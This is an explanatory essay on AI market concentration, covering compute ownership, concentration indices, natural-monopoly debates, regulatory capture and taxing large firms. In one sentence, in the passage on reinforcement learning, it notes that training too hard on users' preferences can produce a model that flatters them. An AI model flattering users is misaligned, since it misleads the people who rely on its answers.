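# Does AI market concentration make the industry easier to tax and regulate, or easier for it to capture government?

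## What is the claimed trade-off?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few companies own most of the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and a partly overlapping group builds the most capable models. Some economists and political scientists expect a government to tax and supervise a handful of large firms more easily than thousands of small ones. Others expect the large firms to shape the taxes and supervision to suit themselves. They could both be right, in which case the trade-off is that concentration would give a government more ability to tax and regulate the industry but less freedom to use it.

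### The layers of the industry

An AI product depends on a chain of separate markets, which economists usually call layers, with chips at the bottom. The American company Nvidia designs the graphics processing units that do much of the calculation, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print their circuits. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) lists these three among the firms that dominate production in this layer.

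Data centres and cloud services come next. The companies that own data centres at the largest scale are called hyperscalers, here meaning Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Cloud providers fill their data centres with chips and sell the processing power, or compute, to AI developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, notes that firms in this part of the chain increasingly hold stakes in one another and sign investment partnerships, so competitors may be less independent than they look.

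The third layer is the models themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, include specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google, for which models are one business among many. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Leadership changes faster in this layer than in chips or cloud. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* found that developers offering the best available quality for a given price kept that position for only a few months.

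The top layer consists of applications such as chatbots, coding assistants, and software for banks and hospitals. Firms of every size sell them, and many pay to use another company's model.

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) adds data and data tools as a fifth layer and maps the twenty largest AI firms across all five. Specialised chipmakers such as TSMC and ASML mostly operate in one layer. Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet operate in most or all of them, as do Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little in the chip and cloud markets, although both are building capacity there through partnerships and investment deals.

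### Size, market share and integration

The phrase "a few large firms" combines three properties that don't always occur together. Absolute size is a firm's revenue, profit or investment across all markets. Market share is its portion of sales in one market. A firm is vertically integrated if it operates in several layers of the supply chain.

TSMC has a commanding share of one layer and little presence in the others. Apple is one of the most valuable companies in the world and has some role in most layers, but it earns much of its money from phones. Frost and colleagues report valuations for whole companies and don't divide them between layers, so a valuation in the trillions is not evidence that a firm controls any AI market.

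Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Four firms with 25 percent each give an index of 2,500, while one firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 5,200. Both markets have four companies to inspect, but only the second has one that can more or less set the terms for everybody else. The argument that a few firms are easy to supervise therefore depends mainly on the number of firms, rather than on how concentrated the market is.

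Integration can change while concentration stays the same. Suppose a company has 40 percent of the cloud market and 30 percent of the market for models, and a court separates the two businesses. Both successors are smaller than the original company and neither is integrated, but the concentration index in each market is unchanged.

These differences matter because each attribute affects government differently. Size largely determines how much a firm can spend on politics and how much a country would lose if the firm invested elsewhere. A high share of one market lets a firm charge well above cost. Integration can make accounts harder to read, since much of the trade is between divisions of one company at prices the company chooses. The OECD warns that integration also lets a firm favour its own products and bundle AI with services customers already use.

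### The two claims

Both sides of the argument rely on the idea of economic rent, which is income above what is needed to make someone supply a product or investment. Suppose a company would build a $100 million data centre for any return of at least $8 million a year, because it could earn that much elsewhere. If the centre brings in $30 million a year, the rent is $22 million. A tax that takes half of the rent leaves the company with $19 million, so it still builds the centre. But if a second centre would earn only $8 million, a tax that takes half of all its income leaves $4 million, so nobody builds it.

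Rent is harder to measure than to define, particularly in a risky industry. If one such project in three succeeds and the other two earn nothing, the average return is $10 million, and an investor could have expected a rent of $2 million per project beforehand. A tax authority that looks only at the successful project will calculate its rent as $22 million.

Those who argue that concentration helps government say that it leaves fewer taxpayers to audit, larger rents to tax and fewer sites to inspect. Their argument is about state capacity, a government's practical ability to collect taxes, obtain information and enforce rules. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, a study of how to measure state capacity across countries, Hanson and Sigman (2021) explain that to raise revenue, a state must reach the people it taxes, gather and keep information about them, employ trustworthy officials and be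 able to enforce payment. All of this takes staff. A tax office with 200 specialists can assign 40 to each of five companies, but if there are 500 companies, it has fewer than one specialist for every two.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) also make a version of this argument about safety in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They reason that a developer under heavy competitive pressure may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a more concentrated industry might take better account of the dangers it creates. They also think the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market at lower total cost than two or more, because training costs a great deal and each further use costs little. If that is right, governments may have no choice but to supervise a few dominant firms, and Vipra and Korinek suggest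 rules like those for public utilities.

The opposing argument is that when an industry has only a few firms, each has a lot at stake, they can coordinate easily, and the government depends on them. A rule that costs an industry $10 billion costs each of five equal firms $2 billion, which is reason enough for any one of them to fight it alone. If the industry had 5,000 equal firms, the rule would cost each of them $2 million, and most would hope that others paid for the lobbying. The government's dependence is harder to quantify, but at the end of 2024 the biggest listed AI firms accounted for 21 percent of capital spending by listed American companies outside finance, according to Frost and colleagues. A finance minister has to consider what happens if that spending stops.

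Groups with quite different politics make versions of this second argument. Myers West (2024), in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, writes for the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants stronger enforcement against large technology companies. She argues that a handful of firms control the cloud, data and labour that AI needs, and have shown they are willing to use their economic power against policies that would disturb their business. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, puts more emphasis on expertise. It argues that lawmakers who lack it turn for help to the companies they mean to regulate, and that these companies often end up writing the rules. Both pieces argue for their position more than they test it.

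Vipra and Korinek list growing regulatory capture among the dangers of concentration in the same passage that mentions the possible gain in safety. The two claims are consistent, because both arguments depend on the same money. In the example above, the $22 million of rent makes the data centre worth taxing, and it is also the most that the owner could sensibly spend each year to prevent the tax.

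### Capture and its reverse

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject the common practice of inferring capture merely from a rule's benefit to the industry. On their definition, the shift must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move. Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard will miss some real cases. For AI, it means that a tax break for data centres does not by itself prove capture, since legislators may have granted it because they wanted the data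 centres.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new one. So a government might concede some influence to a few large firms and still regulate them in a way that benefits the public overall.

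State capture occurs when firms shape a country's basic laws and policies for private gain, so it extends beyond influence over a single regulator. The term took hold through research on the former socialist economies, where *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann) found that some firms had shaped the rules of the game to their own advantage. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary administrative corruption, in which a firm takes the rules as given and pays to get around them. Because captors can rewrite the law, their conduct is often legal, and a clean record on bribery is weak evidence that a country is free of state capture. The concept overlaps with regulatory capture, which Carpenter and Moss define to include the content of laws as well as their application. If a chip company persuades one agency to interpret a rule leniently, that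 is regulatory capture. The broader term fits better when a group of companies determines how a country taxes capital, runs its electricity grid and appoints its judges.

Influence can also run from government to business. A ruler who wants to watch citizens or reward allies may find this easier when a few companies hold the data and infrastructure, because there are only a few chief executives to press. Yakovlev (2006), in *The evolution of business*, asks whether Russia had moved from state capture to "business capture", a useful term for this kind of influence in any country.

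Kang's *Crony Capitalism* compares South Korea and the Philippines to explain why influence between business and government might run one way or the other. It classifies business as concentrated or dispersed and political leadership as coherent or fractured. In the Philippines between 1946 and 1972, business demands overwhelmed a state too divided to resist them. This reversed after Ferdinand Marcos imposed martial law in 1972 and used the state to seize wealth for himself and his associates. South Korea had a few dominant conglomerates and a coherent government, which Kang describes as "mutual hostages". Corruption was rampant, but neither side could dictate to the other. Democratisation in 1987 dispersed the state's power and left the government less able to contain the conglomerates' demands.

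If Kang is right, the political effect of concentration depends on the kind of state the firms face. But two developing countries are a narrow base for a general rule, and Kang's account concerns places with weak institutions, so it is less clear how far it applies to the United States or the European Union.

### Ability and willingness

Concentration in the AI industry may make a government more able to tax and regulate it but less willing to do so. The argument that large firms are convenient taxpayers concerns ability, while the argument about capture is mostly about willingness. Much of the disagreement about concentration comes from considering only one of the two.

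The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tax would yield $100 billion if everyone paid in full. With many small firms, the tax office could collect 60 percent of that, and politicians let it pursue 90 percent of what it could collect, so the treasury receives $54 billion. With five large firms, the office could collect 90 percent. Revenue then falls to $45 billion if politicians let it pursue only half of that, but rises to $63 billion if they let it pursue 70 percent. The break-even point is 60 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the example shows why neither evidence of easier auditing nor evidence of heavy lobbying is enough on its own to settle the question. The example also assumes the law is fixed. Firms that can influence enforcement may also have influenced the law, in which case the $100 billion was already lower than it might have been.

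A low tax bill could mean that the tax office cannot trace the profits or that the government prefers not to, and an outside observer usually sees only the bill. For this reason, Hanson and Sigman warn against judging a state's capacity by its effects on society, and look instead at the resources and organisation it has available. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015), a study of cities in Latin America, defines "forbearance" as leniency toward lawbreaking that is deliberate and that the government could revoke. The term applies only where the state could plausibly punish the offences, and Holland calls it weak enforcement when the state lacks the staff or budget to do so.

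Capture is only one reason a government may be unwilling to tax or regulate. Voters may also want it to hold back. In a survey experiment that Holland ran in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce certain property laws served their interests, while 25 percent thought so of a candidate who promised to enforce them. Street vendors and squatters are very different from hyperscalers, but voters may want leniency for hyperscalers too. A government may also fear losing investment to another country, even if no company lobbies it. And large companies don't always get lenient treatment. Frost and colleagues note that the market value of Chinese technology companies has fallen significantly since 2020, after the government tightened antitrust and data rules.

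The difference may show up in penalties. Indonesia requires coal companies to sell part of their output at home at a set price. In *State Capture*, a guide from the democracy organisation International IDEA, Saunders and Malone report that the authorities set the penalties so low that they effectively make non-compliance easier, and that capture by the coal industry may be the reason. The state evidently had the power to write the rule and attach a penalty.

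A government's unwillingness to tax can also reduce its ability to tax later. Holland points out that governments can avoid enforcing the law by withdrawing resources from an agency. A legislature that would rather not tax a few powerful companies can cut the audit budget without saying why. The specialists then leave, and a later government that wants to collect the tax no longer can.

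## How concentrated is AI, and will it stay that way?

Every layer of the industry except applications is concentrated, but to different degrees. Five companies own about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and one company designs about two-thirds of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic earn the most revenue from models, but other developers match the quality of those models within months. This competition reduces the rent that governments could tax and that companies could spend on politics, so whether it lasts matters to both sides of the argument.

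### Who owns the compute

The most detailed public figures come from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed. For example, one of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

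Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner of AI chips, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25 percent of the world total. Almost 4 million of these come from Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for Microsoft (just under 3.5 million), Amazon (roughly 2.5 million), Meta (2.25 million) and Oracle (just over 1 million). All Chinese companies together own a little over 5 percent of the world total. The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses and research laboratories that buy their own chips, and projects backed by governments outside the United States.

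There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses company accounts to estimate who bought them. It divides chip designers' revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then allocates the chips to buyers. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and splits that half between them using analysts' estimates. It then compares the result with each buyer's spending on equipment and buildings. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same figure for 2025 would have implied that a smaller share of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia in a year when Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13 percent.

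Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with different assumptions and reports the median result. For Google's TPUs, 90 percent of the results lie between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. This range doesn't account for every source of error. Epoch cautions that peak speed ignores differences in memory and software, so two chips with the same rating may do different amounts of useful work. It also notes that Nvidia records a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and that weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running. The ownership shares leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch cites an estimate that more than 100,000 were smuggled in 2024, a small number compared with the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

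The five companies' share is therefore less certain than a figure like 71 percent implies. In a newsletter about the same data, Epoch AI put it at about two-thirds, up from around 60 percent at the start of 2024. The two versions differ by several percentage points, but both show an increase.

Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership series because the numbers were not final, and the other evidence for 2026 is mixed. Nvidia said that hyperscalers brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January, and that revenue from its other customers was growing faster. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments of TPU compute between its second and third fiscal quarters. This increase may not raise Google's share, because Google no longer keeps all its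 chips. Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, that Oracle will rent them out, and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments are tied to them.

### Chips, cloud services and models

Chip design is much more concentrated than chip ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 percent of the world total. Google's TPUs account for about 20 percent, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei for most of the rest. These are shares of all the chips sold in recent years, so they change slowly when buyers switch suppliers.

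Competition between chip designers does little to reduce concentration in chip manufacturing. TSMC makes chips for AMD, Google and Amazon as well as for Nvidia, so a cloud company that replaces Nvidia's processors with Google's TPUs still relies on TSMC.

Amazon is the largest cloud provider, followed by Microsoft and Google. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating profit of about $18 billion, according to *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). That is a margin of roughly 39 percent, although the figures include ordinary computing and storage as well as AI. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 percent over the year while Google's more than doubled, so the ranking may change.

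Revenue from models has grown even faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) compares companies by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Outsiders can't calculate a full set of market shares because they don't know precisely how much Google's models earn. Google sells them through subscriptions and its cloud business, and also uses them to improve search and advertising. Any market shares would also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic's run rate was a small fraction of OpenAI's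 at the start of 2025 and about the same size by mid-2026.

### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI barely appears in the ownership estimates, because it rents nearly all of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic does the same, mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers was using in December 2025, whoever owned it. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million.

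The ranges are wide. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, since outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. OpenAI's figure is firmer because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the estimates Epoch made from that disclosure and from OpenAI's cloud spending agreed to within 6 percent. Anthropic's figure depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had.

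These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together they used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold, though not all of those were running yet. Epoch estimates that around 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, which would put the five developers' share at 38 percent. If installation takes six months, 12 million were in operation and the share was 51 percent. Much of the rest runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, as well as smaller developers' models, open-weight models and scientific software.

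OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and that share is likely to grow. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a share of 20 percent doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. Epoch offers this only as an illustration, but spending has kept up so far. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion and OpenAI's growth rate at about threefold a year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He argues that they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that the new chips will do three to five times as much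 work per watt as the previous generation.

The owner and the user of AI chips are useful to a government for different purposes. The owner has the building, the electricity contract and the depreciation allowance, while the user decides what to train. A rule for chip owners would cover Oracle but largely miss OpenAI.

### Calculating the concentration index

Epoch's ownership estimates are detailed enough to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of companies' squared shares. Each company's share is its compute divided by the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and the last column shows that share squared.

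| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world total (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Total for the five | 14.25 | 71.25 | 1,239 |

The other 28.75 percent belongs to owners whose individual shares are mostly unknown, but this hardly affects the index, because squaring gives small owners very little weight. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing and the index is about 1,240. If they are as large as possible without exceeding Oracle, five have 5 percent each and one has 3.75 percent, which adds 139 and brings the index to about 1,380.

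The definition of the market matters much more. All the figures in the next table describe the end of 2025.

| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold, by designer | 4,630 to 4,850 |
| Compute that the five hyperscalers own, counting only those five | 2,440 |
| Compute that the five frontier developers use, counting only those five | 2,220 |
| All AI compute, by owner | 1,240 to 1,380 |
| All operating AI compute, by user | at least 325 |

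In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Chip design is far above that threshold, and ownership of compute is below it. The five frontier developers are above it when measured only against each other, but their shares of all operating compute (taken here as 16 million H100-equivalents) contribute only 325 points.

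Which of these definitions is right depends on the purpose. A start-up can't rent Meta's chips, because Meta has no cloud business, so the start-up has fewer potential suppliers than the ownership table implies. A hospital that needs a model to summarise letters can choose among dozens, including free ones. A bank that wants the best coding agent may have two or three serious options. The index also treats every company as independent, although Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which rents computing power from them and competes with them.

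### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

An index describes a market at one date. The theory of natural monopoly is an attempt to predict where a market will settle, using the industry's costs. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. The industry is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might split the output into Q1 and Q2,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Economists call such a cost function subadditive.

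The usual cause is a large fixed cost. Suppose a developer spends F to train a model and c to answer each query, so its total cost for Q queries is C(Q) = F + cQ. If two developers train equally good models and answer Q1 and Q2 queries, they spend 2F + c(Q1 + Q2) between them. One developer could answer all the queries for F less. If the two models are identical, competition also pushes the price of a query down towards c, so neither developer can recover F. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its price.

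Anthropic's spending gives an idea of the size of F. Epoch AI infers from press reports that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to serving customers. Two companies that each did all of that research and training and served half of those customers would together have spent $10.9 billion, or 60 percent more. The split was similar in the first half of 2026, when less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026).

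A high fixed cost alone doesn't create a natural monopoly. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and can serve at most 100 million people. If there are 50 million customers, one firm is cheaper than two. If there are 200 million, the market needs two data centres, which cost $20 billion whether one firm owns both or two firms own one each. Airlines and power stations also have high fixed costs, yet several firms can share those markets. In AI, a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so training fits the formula above. Serving customers takes more chips and electricity for every query, so it is closer to the data centre example. The case for natural monopoly in AI therefore rests mainly on research and training.

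Narechania made that case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) and added a second mechanism, based on data. The developer of the first product to attract users can see what people ask and which answers they like. It uses that data to improve the product, which attracts more users and extends its lead, much as a social network becomes more useful as more people join. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman combined this argument with evidence that few firms already led the market. They concluded that governments should act early and consider utility-style rules or a public competitor.

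Korinek and Vipra extended their 2023 argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), which emphasises economies of scope: one general model can draft contracts and write software, so a company that has paid for it can enter many markets at little extra cost. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND assessed in 2024 whether the market for these models meets the conditions for natural monopoly. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib regard the economics in all of these works as broadly similar. They object that the analyses were written before it became cheap to imitate leading models and before developers changed how they train them.

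### The case for lasting competition

Goldstein and Salib agree that building the world's best model is enormously expensive, but they argue that matching last year's best is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib call this fast following and give two reasons to expect it to continue.

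Epoch researchers estimate that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. But it would still cost about $600 million after six months, so better methods alone can't make near-frontier models cheap in that time.

The other reason is that performance follows a power law in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power of −0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute then has an error only about 12 percent higher, since 10 to the power of 0.05 is 1.12. How much this helps the smaller developer depends on what customers do with the model. In a task with a hundred steps, a slightly higher chance of error at each step can determine whether the whole task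 succeeds.

Critics of the DeepSeek comparison point out that $5 million covers the training run but not the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

Goldstein and Salib respond to the argument about data by saying that developers no longer improve models mainly by collecting more text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on how many good problems and practice environments a developer's engineers can build. Records of what users typed contribute little to this, and training too hard on users' preferences can produce a model that flatters them. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models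 have to learn practical trades by watching people work, but consider the current evidence for that weak. They also note that people pay for more than one model because the products differ in style and strengths, which makes it harder for one firm to serve everybody.

Goldstein and Salib are less persuasive about the size of fixed costs. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with about $5 billion for answering queries and more than $13 billion in revenue, and conclude that fixed costs are modest for the size of the market. But a final training run is only part of what a developer spends on research. Epoch has estimated that experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At Anthropic, research and training cost more than serving customers in both 2025 and early 2026. That is a large fixed cost, even if much of it goes toward staying ahead rather than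 entering the market.

### Testing the two accounts

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones is a fairly direct measure of how quickly competitors can catch up. Goldstein and Salib put it at about six months. Epoch AI's June 2026 *Epoch Brief* found that it had averaged only four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. On Epoch's capabilities index, the gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in which nobody can afford to follow the leader.

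Imitators have captured much less of the revenue. Anthropic's sales more than tripled in one quarter while free models of nearly the same quality were available, so many customers must think a four-month lead is worth paying for. Prices haven't fallen to the cost of serving customers either. Epoch's figures for Anthropic in 2025 imply a gross margin of 40 percent, meaning the company kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute used to answer queries. Anthropic had the pricing power of a firm with few close rivals, but the same figures show a loss of about $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, because it spent more than its gross profit on research to stay ahead of those rivals.

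The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Falling costs help imitators sell last year's capabilities for almost nothing. But a monopolist whose costs fell that quickly would probably lower its prices too, so the decline doesn't prove that the market is competitive. Customers have responded by using far more AI, and researchers at Epoch estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply it grows three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a processor rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. In a shortage like this, much of the gain goes to companies that already have chips or long contracts for them, which new entrants lack.

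Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, also helps followers catch up. It gives the follower part of the leader's research without having to repeat it, so the follower pays much less than F. But because distillation depends on a stronger model, it brings a follower close to the frontier and gives it little help in passing it. Leading developers also prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. If they learn to enforce that prohibition, or keep their best models for internal use, the lag could lengthen.

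Export controls also work against followers. DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the main providers of open-weight models, are Chinese, and American rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Epoch found that China's share of AI compute had fallen over time, and that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power in 2025, when official Nvidia exports paused after the rules tightened. Chinese developers still kept close to the frontier, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that followers can catch up at low cost. But the controls also mean that part of the American firms' lead comes from government policy, which a theory based on the industry's costs leaves out, and that Washington can make the market more or less concentrated by changing a licence requirement.

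Capital spending is the best evidence for those who expect more concentration. Epoch AI projects that the hyperscalers will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. It also reports that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so even the world's richest companies would have to borrow or draw on savings to sustain it. Downing reports that Anthropic alone has signed about $800 billion of chip contracts. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for a company whose revenue is multiplying, but it is little evidence that a company with no revenue could raise enough to become the sixth frontier developer. Even SpaceXAI, which had more compute than almost any newcomer could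 hope for, began renting some of it to Anthropic and Google in 2026.

The evidence fits an oligopoly at the frontier, with cheap imitation close behind. No single firm seems about to supply the whole market for models, but a small group could well keep the most profitable part of it, particularly if OpenAI and Anthropic keep taking a larger share of new compute. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that the AI laboratories are becoming hyperscalers. If so, the industry would become more integrated even if its concentration index did not change.

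### What happens to the tax base if competition removes the rents

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have huge revenues but thin profit margins. The world economy grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition with each other and with imitators holds their profit margins to around 1 percent, similar to those of American grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit. Goldstein and Salib present this as one plausible outcome among many.

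The four companies would then have combined revenue of $40 trillion and combined profit of $400 billion. A 25 percent tax on their profits would raise $100 billion, or about 0.015 percent of world output. A rent tax, which leaves the normal return on investment untaxed, would raise less and possibly nothing. A 1 percent tax on revenue would equal their entire profit, so they would have to pass it on to customers through higher prices. A government that had planned to fund itself by taxing a few enormous AI companies could easily identify them but would collect little revenue from them.

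Most of the benefit would instead reach people and businesses as cheap services. A government could still tax it through wages, consumption and the profits of companies that use AI. But it would then be collecting from millions of taxpayers, so having few AI developers to audit would help little.

Rents could also survive elsewhere in the supply chain. If AI developers compete hard while chips remain scarce, the developers' customers will pay higher prices because of the scarcity, and chip and cloud companies will collect the rents. Goldstein and Salib accept that another company in the supply chain might capture the surplus, and mention TSMC and ASML. Amazon's cloud business already has a 39 percent margin, far higher than a grocer's. Where these rents arise would determine which governments could tax them most easily. The United States can tax Nvidia and Amazon directly, but TSMC's profits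 arise mostly in Taiwan and ASML's in the Netherlands.

Goldstein and Salib would like to see an outcome in between, where each leader earns unusually high profits for a few months before imitators catch up. They draw on the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from an improvement. These profits look like rent once the model exists, because the company would keep selling it for less, but the prospect of earning them is the reason to fund the research. A government that taxed them as pure rent might collect a lot in the first year and have fewer new models to tax later.

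Thin margins wouldn't necessarily make the companies politically weak. Goldstein and Salib expect the four firms in their scenario to be immensely powerful even without market power. Each would still earn $100 billion a year in profit, and the rest of the economy would depend on them for 6 percent of its output. The government would have little to gain from taxing them and a great deal to lose if they stopped investing.

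## Why might a few large firms be easier to tax?

Large companies have trouble hiding income because they keep formal accounts and many of their employees could expose a fraud. They also collect other people's taxes along with their own. These advantages for the government would remain even if competition removed the rents from AI. If the rents survive, governments have a further reason to want large taxpayers, since a well-designed tax on rent does not deter investment. But large companies are also the best at avoiding tax legally, and researchers disagree about whether they pay higher or lower rates than smaller ones.

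### Firms as tax collectors

In rich countries, most tax reaches the government through a company rather than directly from the person who owes it. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) calls these companies fiscal intermediaries. An employer reports each worker's wages to the tax office and often withholds the tax before paying the worker. The paper cites American figures from 2012, in which the evasion rate was 56 percent for personal income with little or no such reporting and under 5 percent for income with a lot of it.

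An employer and its workers could agree to report low wages and share the tax they save. Kleven and colleagues explain why this agreement breaks down in a large firm. A complex business needs accurate records, many employees use them, and any one of those employees might reveal them because of a grudge, a guilty conscience or a simple mistake. If each of N employees has a probability ε of doing so, the probability that someone does is

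P = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

A firm that evades $1 of tax gains $1, but if it is exposed, it must pay that dollar plus a fine of θ dollars. Evasion is therefore worthwhile only if P(1 + θ) is less than 1, where P is the chance of exposure. Suppose the fine is half the evaded tax and each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing the records. Evasion then stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes two-thirds. A firm with 20 employees has an 18 percent chance of exposure, so it cheats, while a firm with 110 has a 67 percent chance and reports honestly, even with a modest fine and no random audits.

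Random audits in Denmark found less evasion in firms with more employees, which fits this account. Across more than 50 countries, governments also collect more tax relative to the size of the economy where a larger share of people work in firms with at least ten employees. The cross-country pattern is weaker evidence because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

The theory works less well for corporate profits than for wages because a company can limit the fraud to a few people. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that large firms mostly evade corporate tax through illegal shelters that only a few accountants understand. If ten people know about a shelter, the chance of exposure in the example above is under 10 percent, however many others the company employs. The United States tries to raise that chance by paying informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax recovered in cases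 worth more than $2 million. Someone who exposed a shelter hiding $1 billion of tax could collect at least $150 million.

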